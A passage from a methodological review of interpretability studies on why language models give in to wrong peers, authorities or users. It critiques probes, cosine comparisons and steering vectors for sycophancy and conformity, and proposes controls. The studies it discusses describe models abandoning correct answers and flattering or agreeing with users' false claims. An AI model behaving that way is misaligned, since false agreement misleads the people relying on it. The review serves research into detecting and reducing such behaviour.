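Here S is 3.5 and I is 4, so the rule predicts that the model will keep its answer. But it switches, because the logit of Peterhouse has fallen by 1.

To test the rule, Zhang and Chen plotted S against I for each trial and fitted a straight line between trials where the model complied and trials where it resisted:

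| Model | Fitted boundary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | S = 1.570 × I − 1.525 | 86.0% |
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | S = 0.870 × I − 7.036 | 89.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | S = 1.156 × I − 2.179 | 72.6% |

They conclude that compliance is a deterministic result of competition between the two signals. But the high accuracies for Qwen and InternLM3 are mostly to be expected from the definitions. Llama's low accuracy is surprising and suggests that the pressure also changed the right answer's logit by amounts that varied from trial to trial.

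Another problem with the boundaries is that logits from different prompts are not directly comparable, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a longer prompt lowered every logit by 7, S would be −7 even though the probabilities had not changed. This may explain the line for InternLM3. When I is 4, the boundary is at S = −3.6, so the line predicts compliance even if the wrong answer's logit stays the same. The large negative intercept lowers the S needed for compliance, which contradicts Zhang and Chen's interpretation that it protects against weak social signals.

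Comparing the gap between the two answers in each prompt would remove this problem but make the prediction entirely circular, because the change in that gap, minus I, is exactly the gap under pressure. An independent test would have to predict compliance from something other than the final logits, such as activations from an earlier layer.

Their results on confidence are more informative and fit less well with the idea that the two pressures are interchangeable. Qwen2.5-7B complied with the agents more often than with the user at the same level of confidence. Under aggressive pressure from the agents, it complied in more than 60 per cent of cases even when its confidence in the right answer had been almost total. A single direction could still account for this if the agents moved the activations further along it. Projecting both sets of trials onto one direction would test that.

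### Majority, expertise, rank and role

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, reports separate representations for different kinds of influence. The study gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two instructions that it could not follow at once, such as to write at least ten sentences and to write fewer than five. Each prompt gave one of them, the primary instruction, more authority in one of four ways:

| Kind of conflict | Primary instruction | Secondary instruction |
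|---|---|---|
| Role | System prompt | User |
| Rank | Chief executive | Intern |
| Expertise | The journal *Nature* | Personal blog |
| Consensus | Majority | Minority |

The consensus prompts introduced the majority's instruction with text such as "Over 90% of professionals in a recent industry survey reported doing this". Across 120,000 prompts, the instructions covered language, word count, sentence count and keyword use. Because these instructions are neither true nor false, a model can follow the majority's choice of format without giving up a fact. The results may therefore not apply to the trials in conformity experiments.

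Zeng trained logistic probes at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the response would follow the primary instruction, the secondary one or neither. The AUROC rose quickly until around layer 10 and was above 0.89 for all four kinds of conflict.

This figure is less impressive than it looks because it pools the three outcomes. If the model followed the primary instruction in 80 per cent of trials, the secondary in 15 per cent and neither in 5 per cent, a probe that ignored the activations and assigned those three probabilities to every trial would have a pooled AUROC of 0.875. Zeng notes that the outcomes were unbalanced, so separate AUROCs for each outcome would be more informative.

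The study then compared the probes' weights at layer 12. The weights for predicting that the model would follow the primary instruction were similar across the rank, expertise and consensus probes. All three were close to orthogonal to the role probe's weights, with cosines near zero or slightly negative. The same pattern appeared when the probes read the attention output or the residual stream instead of the feed-forward output.

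These directions separate social cues from the system role, but not consensus from other social cues. If the comparison is sound, it supports a shared direction for consensus and authority. The gap between the social cues and the role may simply be due to where the instructions were placed. In the role prompts, the two instructions were in different messages, while in the others they were both in the user's message. A probe that used the position of each instruction would need different weights for the two layouts. Placing the majority's instruction in the system message would help separate position from authority.

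#### Which instruction affects the first word

Zeng also measured how much the words of each instruction contributed to the first token of the response. At each attention head, an earlier token contributes a vector, scaled by how much attention it receives. The dot product of this vector with the predicted token's output vector shows how much that earlier token raised or lowered the prediction. The study added up these contributions for each instruction and divided each total by the sum of the two, to get each instruction's share. It reports these results for role and consensus:

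| Result | Role | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| The primary instruction had the larger share | 6.5% | 71.0% |
| The two shares had opposite signs | 25.6% | 16.4% |
| The primary share was positive and the secondary negative | 10.9% | 71.7% |

For consensus, the last row is presumably a percentage of the 16.4 per cent of prompts with opposite signs. The caption describes all three rows as percentages of all prompts, which can't be right here because the last row counts only some of that 16.4 per cent.

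Zeng concludes that the model detects conflicts between the system and the user more often, but resolves conflicts consistently only for social cues. The table doesn't show that detecting a conflict affects which instruction has the larger share. The majority's instruction had the larger share in 71.7 per cent of cases when the shares had opposite signs, and the figure for the remaining prompts works out at 70.9 per cent.

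The shares are also easy to misread. If the primary instruction's total is −3 and the secondary's is 1, their sum is −2 and the shares are 1.5 and −0.5. The method would count this as a win for the primary instruction, although its words made the predicted token less likely. The larger share goes to the instruction whose total is larger in size, whether that instruction made the response more or less likely.

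#### Steering from role to consensus

Because the model followed majorities more than system prompts, Zeng tried to make it treat system prompts like majorities. Zeng subtracted the average activation for role conflicts from the average for consensus conflicts, then added multiples of the difference to the model's activations on new role conflicts. In one test, the system prompt required fewer than five words about China's capital, and the user asked for at least 30. At strengths of 2 and 5, the model wrote a long paragraph, as the user wanted. At 7 the response was shorter, and at 10 it was the nonsensical "I is a fascinating city known at the West."

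In another test, one instruction asked for the word "like" at least ten times and the other asked for it fewer than two times. At strength 8, the model used the word 20 times when the system prompt asked for at least ten, and 339 times when the user did. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following, whoever gives the instruction. The vector clearly did not make the model favour the system prompt, but the broader conclusion rests on a few examples, some barely readable. A damaged model may repeat a word hundreds of times without following any instruction, and a random vector of the same length also changed the length of some responses.

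### Agreement, truth and praise

The most detailed evidence for separate directions concerns a single user. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied three behaviours, using questions the model reliably answered correctly on its own. Agreeing with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5 counts as sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with a user who says it is 6 counts as genuine agreement. The third behaviour is sycophantic praise, such as telling a mathematics professor that the question is brilliant.

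The researchers computed a difference of means for each behaviour at the end of the response, so the directions describe finished responses and do not predict them. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovered after layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both in every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

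Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two kinds of agreement separately, even when they look the same in its output. But sycophantic agreement always repeats a false claim and genuine agreement always repeats a true one. Two ordinary features, agreement and truth, would produce the same geometry. Suppose agreeing with the user adds a vector **A** to the average activation and giving a true answer adds **T**:

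| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees with the user** | **A** + **T** | **A** |
| **Disagrees with the user** | **T** | **0** |

The study compares each behaviour with all other responses. If the four cells are equally common, the directions are:

> sycophantic agreement: **A** − (**A** + **T** + **T** + **0**)/3 = ⅔(**A** − **T**)
>
> genuine agreement: (**A** + **T**) − (**A** + **T** + **0**)/3 = ⅔(**A** + **T**)

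If **A** and **T** are at right angles, the cosine between the two directions is:

> (‖**A**‖² − ‖**T**‖²) / (‖**A**‖² + ‖**T**‖²)

This value is close to 1 when the activations contain almost no information about truth, and 0 when **T** is as long as **A**. The fall from 0.99 to 0.07 would mean that **T** grew from 7 per cent to 93 per cent of the length of **A**, which is plausible if the model computes whether a statement is true only in its middle layers. This would explain the fall without a separate representation of sycophancy.

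The same two features could explain the steering results. Adding the sycophantic direction to Qwen3-30B changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 points across layers, and the other two behaviours by about 1 point at most. If that direction is **A** − **T**, adding it pushes the model towards agreement and towards false answers. Both effects would make the model more likely to repeat a user's false claim, but they would oppose each other when the claim is true, which would explain why genuine agreement barely changes.

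The researchers also removed each behaviour's directions from the activations and tried to detect all three behaviours again. Each behaviour became undetectable when its own directions were removed, but this was bound to happen because the method scored trials along a direction it had just removed. The other two behaviours remained detectable in later layers, which is the useful finding. The evidence is more convincing for praise than for the two kinds of agreement, because praise varied independently of whether the claim was true.

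Researchers who study consensus without balancing truth and endorsement could find the same geometry and wrongly conclude that harmful conformity has its own representation.

### Named ballots and informed peers

Bito and colleagues looked for an internal difference between normative and informational conformity. Besides the named ballot, their behavioural evidence for normative conformity includes a test in which they told models that the vote would count in a performance review. This raised conformity in five of the six models, including GPT-5.1, which the named ballot alone had not affected.

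The researchers cautiously suggest that the two kinds of conformity may also have different representations in the earlier layers of Llama-3.1-70B. Their evidence is the negative cosine between the vectors for a named ballot and for informed peers. They computed each vector by changing one sentence of the prompt.

However, the vectors measure the effect of two sentences rather than conformity. A sentence about ballots and a sentence about wall colour and lighting should produce different vectors in any competent language model. The comparison uses no information about which option the model chose. The model followed its peers in every trial with the named ballot, so there were no trials in which it resisted to compare with those in which it conformed.

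One control would be to make the same change of sentence in prompts that give no peer opinions:

> (named − secret, with peers' opinions) − (named − secret, without them)

The difference keeps only the part of the ballot's effect that depends on having peers to follow. The researchers could compute the same difference for the sentence about the room and compare the two. They could also use several paraphrases of each sentence to measure the cosine between vectors for the same kind of influence, as a baseline for judging the cosine between different kinds.

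### How to compare two directions

The two directions need to come from the same model, layer, token position and fitting method. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of probe for the same behaviour and treats cosines well below 1 as a sign of genuinely different directions. The vectors do differ, but the model need not have several representations, because two fitting methods can give nearly orthogonal directions for the same classes, as the earlier comparison showed.

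#### The highest and lowest cosines to expect

Noise lowers the cosine between two estimated directions, so even two estimates of the same direction will not reach 1. To find the ceiling, a researcher can split the questions for each direction into two halves with no overlap, compute the direction in each half, and take the cosine *r* between them. The full sample has less noise than a half, and for a difference of means its reliability is approximately:

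> reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

The highest expected cosine between two different directions is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If *r* is 0.5 for a consensus direction and 0.6 for an authority direction, their reliabilities are 0.67 and 0.75, and the highest expected cosine is 0.71. An observed cosine of 0.40 then corresponds to a true cosine of about 0.40/0.71, or 0.57.

A direction's stability should be tested on halves of the subjects that do not overlap. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) computes an authority direction on ten random halves of its subjects and compares the results. Two halves drawn independently share about half their subjects, so noise from the shared subjects would give an average cosine of about 0.5 even if authority had no effect.

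A shared reference class has the same effect. Kumar and Chopra, whose title states that deference to sources and agreement with users are "not interchangeable", computed one direction for a wrong source and another for a wrong user. They got both by subtracting the same average for neutral prompts. If the three averages are equally noisy and neither cue has any effect, the two directions have an expected cosine of about 0.5 because they share the noise from the neutral trials. Using different neutral questions for each direction avoids this.

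Correlated activations further raise the cosine expected by chance. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. If the activations vary mostly along 17 directions, as in the earlier calculation for a small Qwen model, the typical value is about 0.24. Shuffling the labels and recomputing both directions, as Lee did, gives the range of cosines to expect by chance.

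#### Testing each probe on the other's trials

A cosine treats every dimension equally, including those in which the activations hardly vary. A more practical test is to train a probe on one kind of trial and score the other kind with it, in both directions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* did this for factual sycophancy, where a user rejects a correction, and opinion sycophancy, where a user rejects a neutral view. It also computed the cosine between the difference-of-means directions:

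| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe on opinion trials | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe on factual trials | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Combined probe on factual trials | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Combined probe on opinion trials | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Cosine between directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

The study concludes that Gemma represents the two kinds of sycophancy in much the same way and Llama represents them more separately. Steering results support this. In Llama, steering with the direction from the same kind of sycophancy changed the rate of factual sycophancy by up to 22 points and the rate of opinion sycophancy by up to 59, while steering with the direction from the other kind changed them by only 11 and 19.

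But the combined probe worked as well in Llama as the specialised ones. This can happen even when the specialised directions are orthogonal. If factual sycophancy moves activations by (1, 0) and opinion sycophancy moves them by (0, 1), the direction (0.71, 0.71) detects both, with 71 per cent of the original gap in each case. A single direction can therefore detect two kinds of pressure even when each also has its own direction. Training one probe on consensus and authority together will probably produce a shared direction whether or not the model represents them separately.

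Shared wording can also make transfer look better than it is. In Gemma, a classifier that was given only the text of the replies had an AUROC of 0.97 for factual sycophancy and 0.91 for opinion sycophancy, close to the probes' 0.98 and 0.93. The probe may have transferred partly because sycophantic replies of both kinds contain phrases such as "You are absolutely right".

#### A test for consensus

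No published study appears to have compared consensus with authority in this way. A suitable experiment could avoid neutral prompts altogether by comparing a strong and a weak version of each cue. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* uses this design for authority. It subtracts the average for low-authority prompts from the average for high-authority ones while holding the correct answer fixed. In the Cambridge example, an authority pair could be:

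> A Cambridge historian said that it is King's College.

> A passing tourist said that it is King's College.

A consensus pair could be:

> Four people answered this question. All of them said King's College.

> Four people answered this question. One of them said King's College.

Both prompts in each pair have the same number of words and give the wrong answer once, so length and repetition can't produce the direction. If v<sub>c</sub> is the consensus direction and v<sub>a</sub> the authority direction, both of length one, the part of the consensus direction that authority does not share is:

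> v<sub>c</sub> − (v<sub>c</sub> · v<sub>a</sub>) v<sub>a</sub>

Kumar and Chopra similarly remove from their authority direction the component along a direction for the model's usual assistant persona. Even if the consensus and authority directions had a cosine of 0.8, removing the authority component from a unit-length consensus vector would leave a remainder of length 0.6, so a high cosine alone would not rule out a component specific to consensus.

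The remainder would probably separate the prompts above, if only by detecting the words "all" and "one". A fairer test would use questions and wordings that were not used to compute either direction, such as a poll in which 95 or 5 per cent of people chose King's College. If the remainder still gave higher scores to answers with more support, the model would have a direction for consensus that was not just a direction for authority.

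## Whether moving along the direction changes the answer

Even a direction specific to consensus might have no effect on what the model answers, and researchers need steering to find out.

### Why decoding does not show use

Suppose the peers' answers change two entries of an activation, but later layers use only the first to choose an answer. A probe that reads the second entry could detect the consensus perfectly, even though changing that entry wouldn't change the answer. The probe can't reveal this because it is fitted without any information about what later layers do with the activations.

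*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) found such a gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study examined an existing truth probe using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features. The features closest to the probe's direction overlapped by only about 12 per cent with those that mattered most to the model's outputs. Removing features in both groups changed up to 27 per cent of outputs, compared with 6 per cent for equally large sets of features that only the probe relied on and 1 per cent for equally large random sets.

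*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision model that counts objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions changed the model's count, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count at the same positions, but changing the activations there had no effect on the model's answer. The layer where a consensus probe scores highest may therefore be a poor place to steer.

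### Adding and removing a direction

For an activation *h* and a direction *v* of length one, the two basic interventions are:

> adding: h′ = h + αv
>
> removing: h′ = h − (h · v) v

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes in the opposite direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early use of removal by Elazar and colleagues, who found a direction with a probe, removed it and measured how much the model's performance changed.

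In the earlier three-number example, the activation was (3, 4, 4) when the model gave in and answered King's College. Removing the cue direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) leaves (0, 4, 0). The cue projection is now 0, but the projection on the yielding direction (0, 1, 0) is still 4. If the answer depends on the yielding direction, the model will still answer King's College.

A projection of 0 is not always neutral. If trials without a cue have an average projection of 40 and trials with a cue average 45, removing the direction creates an activation unlike either class. A gentler version moves the projection to the average without a cue, a<sub>0</sub>:

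> h′ = h − (h · v − a<sub>0</sub>) v

Changing only the last token at one layer may also have little lasting effect, because later layers can use attention to copy information about the peers' answers back from earlier tokens. Removing the direction at more tokens and layers prevents this, but it also disturbs the model more.

Values of α are not comparable between studies. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers sycophancy, uses a strength of 2,000 in a Gemma model and 200 in a Qwen model. Others scale the vector first:

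| Study | Vector added | Size of the change when α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *Playing Devil's Advocate* | αv | One unit |
| *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* | α(μ<sub>disagree</sub> − μ<sub>agree</sub>) | The distance between the class averages |
| *Silent Dissent* | α‖h‖v | The length of the activation |

### The controls

Any large enough change to the activations can change an answer, so the first control is a set of random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens. *Playing Devil's Advocate* compares each of its vectors with random ones at the same strength. This control can be too weak, because a random vector in a space of several thousand dimensions points mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary. Two stricter controls are a difference of means computed with shuffled labels and a direction from unrelated prompts. For example, Marks and Tegmark's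 direction for likely text also changed judgements of truth.

The researcher also needs trials in which the group is right, since methods that make a model resist wrong peers often make it reject right ones too. A third set of trials has no group at all, to show whether the vector changes the model's accuracy on its own. Together, the three kinds of trial can distinguish several effects:

| Effect of the vector | Switches to a wrong group | Corrections from a right group | Accuracy alone |
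|---|---|---|---|
| Less deference to wrong groups only | Fall | No change | No change |
| Less attention to any group | Fall | Fall | No change |
| Better answers in general | Fall | No change or rise | Rise |
| Damage to the model | Unpredictable | Fall | Fall |

No published study appears to have run all these controls on a direction computed from scripted peers. Zeng's consensus vector changed the model's responses but did not make the model favour the intended instruction. The better evidence comes from studies of models that agree with a single user.

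### A vector that reduced agreement with true facts

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, published in June 2026, shows why trials with correct statements matter. The paper covers 25 topics, each with two opposing positions, such as "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round". In each trial, the user states one position and asks Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether it agrees. On seven topics, including whether cats or dogs are better pets, the model usually agreed with whichever side the user took.

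The steering vector was the average layer 8 activation before a disagreeing reply minus the average before an agreeing one. It was meant to reduce sycophancy, and at a strength of 2 it nearly eliminated agreement on those seven topics. But it also reduced agreement with six true scientific statements by 20 per cent. That agreement had averaged 89 per cent, so it fell to about 70 per cent, whether the 20 per cent is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. An evaluation that used only the false statements would not have shown this drop, because the model almost never agreed with them even without steering.

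The effect on the sycophantic topics was still much larger. Agreement on those topics started at 93.2 per cent and fell by 88.9 per cent. Agreement with true statements that had a similar starting rate, 95.7 per cent, fell by only 14.3 per cent. The study describes this as puzzling, because the vector was equally aligned with the main components of both kinds of agreement.

A simple explanation is that the model was more likely to agree with the facts to begin with. Suppose the vector lowers the log odds of agreement by 5 in every trial. An agreement rate of 95 per cent (log odds of about 3) would fall to 12 per cent, while a rate of 99.9 per cent (log odds of about 7) would fall only to 88 per cent. With 20 trials per statement, the study could not reliably distinguish those starting rates, so a vector that changed the log odds equally for every statement could produce much of the difference.

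The study also concludes that the model represents sycophantic and factual agreement differently. The main components for the two kinds of agreement had a similarity of 0.15, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. But the sycophantic trials covered subjects such as pets and seasons, while the factual ones covered subjects such as vaccines and evolution, and any split by topic would probably reduce the similarity. Splitting the sycophantic topics into two groups would give a fairer comparison.

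The side effect also depended on the prompt. At a strength of 1, the vector lowered agreement with three true statements from 100 to 97 per cent under the original prompt, which asked the model to answer as a friend having a casual conversation. When the user simply asked whether the statement was right, agreement fell from 100 to 70 per cent. Each figure comes from only 30 trials, but the difference suggests that a vector should be tested in every kind of prompt where it will be used. The method also transferred poorly to Mistral-7B-Instruct, where a strength of 2 lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96 to 85 per cent.

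### Steering attention heads

The choice of component can matter as much as the choice of layer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, published in January 2026, used logistic probes to find where Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B represent giving in to a user who says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" In Gemma, the probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3 per cent on the feed-forward outputs. Among the attention heads, the probes were highly accurate only on a small group in the middle layers.

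Steering gave a different ranking. The researchers pushed the activations away from sycophancy in each component and measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random vectors in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe directions in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
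| Probe directions in feed-forward outputs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe directions in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Only steering the attention heads clearly improved on random vectors, and the evidence is much stronger in Llama than in Gemma. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which would mean that Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama would have abandoned 44 of 85 without steering and 21 of 84 with it. Random vectors in Llama's heads also lowered the rate by 9 percentage points, so about a third of its improvement may have come from disturbing the heads in any direction.

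The intervention did well on the other controls. The accuracy of the models' first answers, before the user objected, hardly changed. The same percentages imply that, after the objection, Gemma corrected 19 of 78 wrong answers without steering and 29 of 74 with it, while Llama corrected 20 of 79 without steering and 18 of 80 with it. So resisting the user did not noticeably reduce how often the models corrected wrong answers. The instructions that Hussain and Nielbo tested did reduce it. The results may differ because the objecting user here named no alternative for the model to accept or reject.

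Steering helped less on other questions. It lowered Gemma's rate from 52.0 to 44.4 per cent on MMLU but only from 52.4 to 51.5 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions. It lowered Llama's rate by 5 points on MMLU, where the instruction to stay truthful worked slightly better, and by 7 points on ARC.

The researchers conclude that intervening on attention heads works better than intervening on the residual stream. However, each layer in Llama adds a weighted combination of its heads' outputs to the residual stream, so adding a vector to the heads also adds a vector there. Adding that resulting vector directly to the residual stream at each steered layer would have had the same effect. The experiment therefore shows that logistic regression found more useful directions in the heads than in the residual stream, perhaps because each head's output contains less unrelated information.

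The study also steered Gemma along a direction for truthfulness. This improved its answers before and after the objection, but the model still abandoned no fewer correct ones. The truthfulness and sycophancy directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 across the heads. A consensus vector could likewise raise accuracy without changing conformity, so the researcher needs to report both.

### Predicting whether a vector will work

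Steering often fails, and a result in one model is weak evidence about another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some performed worse.

Two patterns described earlier in Braun's training activations predicted more reliable steering: the differences for individual questions agreed in direction, and the two classes separated well along the average difference. Braun also found that vectors from seven kinds of training prompt pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed on the same sets. How well a behaviour can be steered may therefore depend more on the behaviour than on the exact prompts.

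A researcher can check both predictors for consensus before steering. If the peers' answers shift the activations in a different direction for each question, steering with a single vector will probably have little effect.

High probe accuracy at a layer does not always mean that steering there will help. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probe accuracy with the benefit of steering across the layers of speech models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.004 for speaker sex or gender in Whisper but 0.64 for speaker age in HuBERT.

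Another predictor uses the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation directly into scores for the next token, as though it came from the last layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how often the lens gave the right token. This accuracy had rank correlations with steering success of 0.63 to 0.92 across layers and 0.86 to 0.91 across concepts. The method depends on a target token, but a consensus vector has to favour a different answer on each question. Measuring a layer's sensitivity to small disturbances doesn't require a target token. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a correlation of −0.71 between this sensitivity and steering success over 26 layers in five model families, so steering tended to work worse in more sensitive layers.

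### What survives of the model's own answer

When a model changes its answer to match its peers, it may have stopped computing its original answer, or it may still compute part of it but output a different one. Steering with a vector can restore the original answer only if the model still has the information to produce it.

*Silent Dissent*, published in October 2026, investigates this with facts that take two steps. For example, the model has to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. To answer Madrid, it must first identify Spain, which nobody mentions. After the model answers, three scripted peers all say Rome, and the model answers again. The researchers look for Spain in its activations just before the second answer. They used only facts for which the model could complete each step and the whole statement. These made up 3 to 9 per cent of their collection.

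They read the activations with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. The lens estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the model's final-layer activations at that position and later ones, averaged over many texts. It uses this estimate to convert the activation into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the calculation as:

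> J = average of ∂h<sub>final</sub> / ∂h
>
> token scores = W N(J h)

Here *h* is the activation at the chosen layer, *N* is the model's final normalisation step and *W* is the matrix that turns final activations into token scores. Like a linear probe, the lens works by projection. It has a direction for each token and ranks tokens by the activation's projection onto those directions. A trained probe gets its direction from labelled trials and can learn any difference between the classes. The lens needs no labels because its directions come from how the model uses activations in ordinary text.

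*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the lens as a first-order approximation to the effect of an activation on later outputs. It can therefore be wrong for a particular prompt, where the effect may differ from the average. The lens also reads only single tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it is most informative in the intermediate layers.

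The results for the four models follow. The score is again a top-100 rate minus the rate for an unrelated link. Here it is calculated for the original link, such as Spain, in trials where the model gave in.

| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Score | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
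| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

With the earlier answer visible, the original link was still readable in three of the four models. The logit lens rarely found the link in the same layers, scoring 0.06 or less. The researchers fixed the layers and hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data, although they changed their layer-selection rule between models.

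The model might have been working backwards from its earlier answer, since Madrid implies Spain. But the link remained readable in all four models when that answer was hidden, so they could compute it from the question alone. Qwen3.5-4B gave in much more often without its earlier answer, which suggests that the answer had been its main reason for holding firm, but Llama gave in less often.

A more sceptical explanation is that the words "Sagrada Familia" activate the model's representation of Spain whatever the model concludes. A control on separate questions makes this less likely. When a coordinator ordered the model to state a wrong link regardless of its beliefs, the score for the original link was at most 0.04 in three of the models, even though the question still named the landmark. In Qwen3.5-4B the score was 0.25, so association may account for some of that model's high score. The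 control also means that a score near zero, such as Llama's 0.03, doesn't show that a model has changed its belief, because a model told what to say may not compute its own answer at all.

The trace is also faint, as the score fell to 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and 0.00 in the other models when the researchers counted only the top 10 tokens. In all four models, the link was weaker when the model switched to its peers' answer than when its peers agreed with its own answer on the same questions.

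The results also come mostly from questions about where people were born or studied, because three of the models never switched to the consensus answer on questions about capitals, and Qwen3.6-27B did so in only a few cases.

#### Restoring the original answer

The researchers then added the lens direction for the original link to the activations of models that had given in. If the model still uses the link, strengthening it should bring back the original answer. At a strength of 0.2, a vector one fifth as long as the activation, the original answer became the most likely one in these shares of cases:

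| Direction added | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original link | 41% | 19% |
| Unrelated link | 8% | 9% |
| Random | 6% | 5% |

Injecting the original link restored at most 4 per cent of answers at any strength in Gemma and none in Llama. Adding the direction for the original answer itself, such as Madrid instead of Spain, restored 66 to 98 per cent of answers across the four models, so injection did not fail in general.

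The result for Qwen3.5-4B convincingly shows that the model can still get from the link to the answer. The result for Qwen3.6-27B is weaker, because its 95 per cent confidence interval (14 to 25 per cent) touches the one for the unrelated link (5 to 14 per cent). The researchers also picked the best strength after seeing the results. For Gemma and Llama, testing one direction at one token may have missed how the models use the link.

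This injection shows what happens when the link is stronger than usual, but it is weaker evidence about whether the faint trace that was already there had any effect. A more direct test would remove the link from models that keep their answer and check whether they then conform. The vector also differs for every question, so the result is not evidence for a general consensus direction that steers all answers.

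The original link persisted over several rounds of pressure. In Qwen3.5-4B, its score fell from 0.86 in the first round to 0.54 in the third among models that gave in every time. But the link was not useful for improving group decisions. In debates between three copies of a model, the researchers used the lens's top-ranked answers as hidden votes. In the first round, these votes were no more accurate than the stated answers in any of the four models.

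### Erased answers under authority

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, followed by a wrong hint such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." The models had to reply with a single letter. A physician's hint lowered accuracy to 15 per cent in Llama, 29 in Qwen and 34 in Gemma, much further than the same hint from a first-year student did.

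In Gemma, the logit lens gave similar results with and without the hint before layer 28. At that layer, the hinted letter abruptly overtook the correct one and stayed ahead in later layers. The same change occurred at layer 17 in Llama and layer 29 in Qwen.

To test whether the correct answer was still present in the model's activations, the researchers trained probes on prompts without a hint to read the correct letter. On questions where the physician changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to about 5 per cent after layer 28, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The accuracy of non-linear probes fell in the same way, and the researchers conclude that the model had erased its knowledge of the answer.

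That conclusion is too strong. Without the hint, the model had answered these questions correctly, so the correct letter was also the letter it was about to produce. A probe that had learned to detect the upcoming letter would score above 90 per cent on them. With the hint, it would detect the physician's letter and almost always be wrong, which is what happened. The non-linear probes don't rule this out, because they were also trained on the prompts without the hint. Training new probes on the hinted prompts would better test whether the correct letter is readable in some other form.

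#### Why the average vector failed

The researchers also computed how the physician's hint changed the activation for each question and added that change to the activation without a hint. This produced the hinted letter in 63 to 82 per cent of cases. Adding the average change over all questions produced it in at most 7 per cent, no better than adding a random vector. They conclude that there is no general direction for trusting an authority.

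Adding a question's own difference, however, simply recreates the hinted activation:

> h<sub>baseline</sub> + (h<sub>physician</sub> − h<sub>baseline</sub>) = h<sub>physician</sub>

The high success rate therefore shows that the last token's activation already contained most of the decision at that layer, not that a separate authority signal was transferred. Adding the average difference was bound to work less well, because part of each difference favours a particular letter, and these parts largely cancel if the hints are spread across A, B, C and D. A general increase in trust would remain after averaging, but the prompt it was added to contained no hint to trust.

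A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers took prompts with a hint from a student or resident and added the average difference in activations between prompts with a physician's hint and prompts with a student's. This also had almost no effect, which is better evidence against a general direction. But they added the difference at the layer where the hinted letter had already overtaken the correct one in the physician prompts. A direction for trust might have worked at an earlier layer, before the model chose a letter. These experiments also tried to cause deference, so they don't show whether subtracting a vector from hinted prompts could restore correct answers.

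### Whether the two findings conflict

The main differences between the studies are:

| | *Silent Dissent* | *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Complete a two-step fact | Choose a letter in a medical question |
| Pressure | Three peers | One hint, attributed to a named role |
| Position | Last token before a worded answer | Last token before a single letter |
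| Information sought | An unstated step towards the answer | The answer itself |
| Read-out | Jacobian lens, without labels | Probes trained on prompts without a hint |

The more important difference between the two studies is what they looked for. Depth doesn't explain their disagreement, since both found their main effects in late layers of some models. Just before a model replies with a letter, the last token's activation has to favour the letter it will produce, so the original letter may be unreadable there even if the model still encodes the knowledge behind it.

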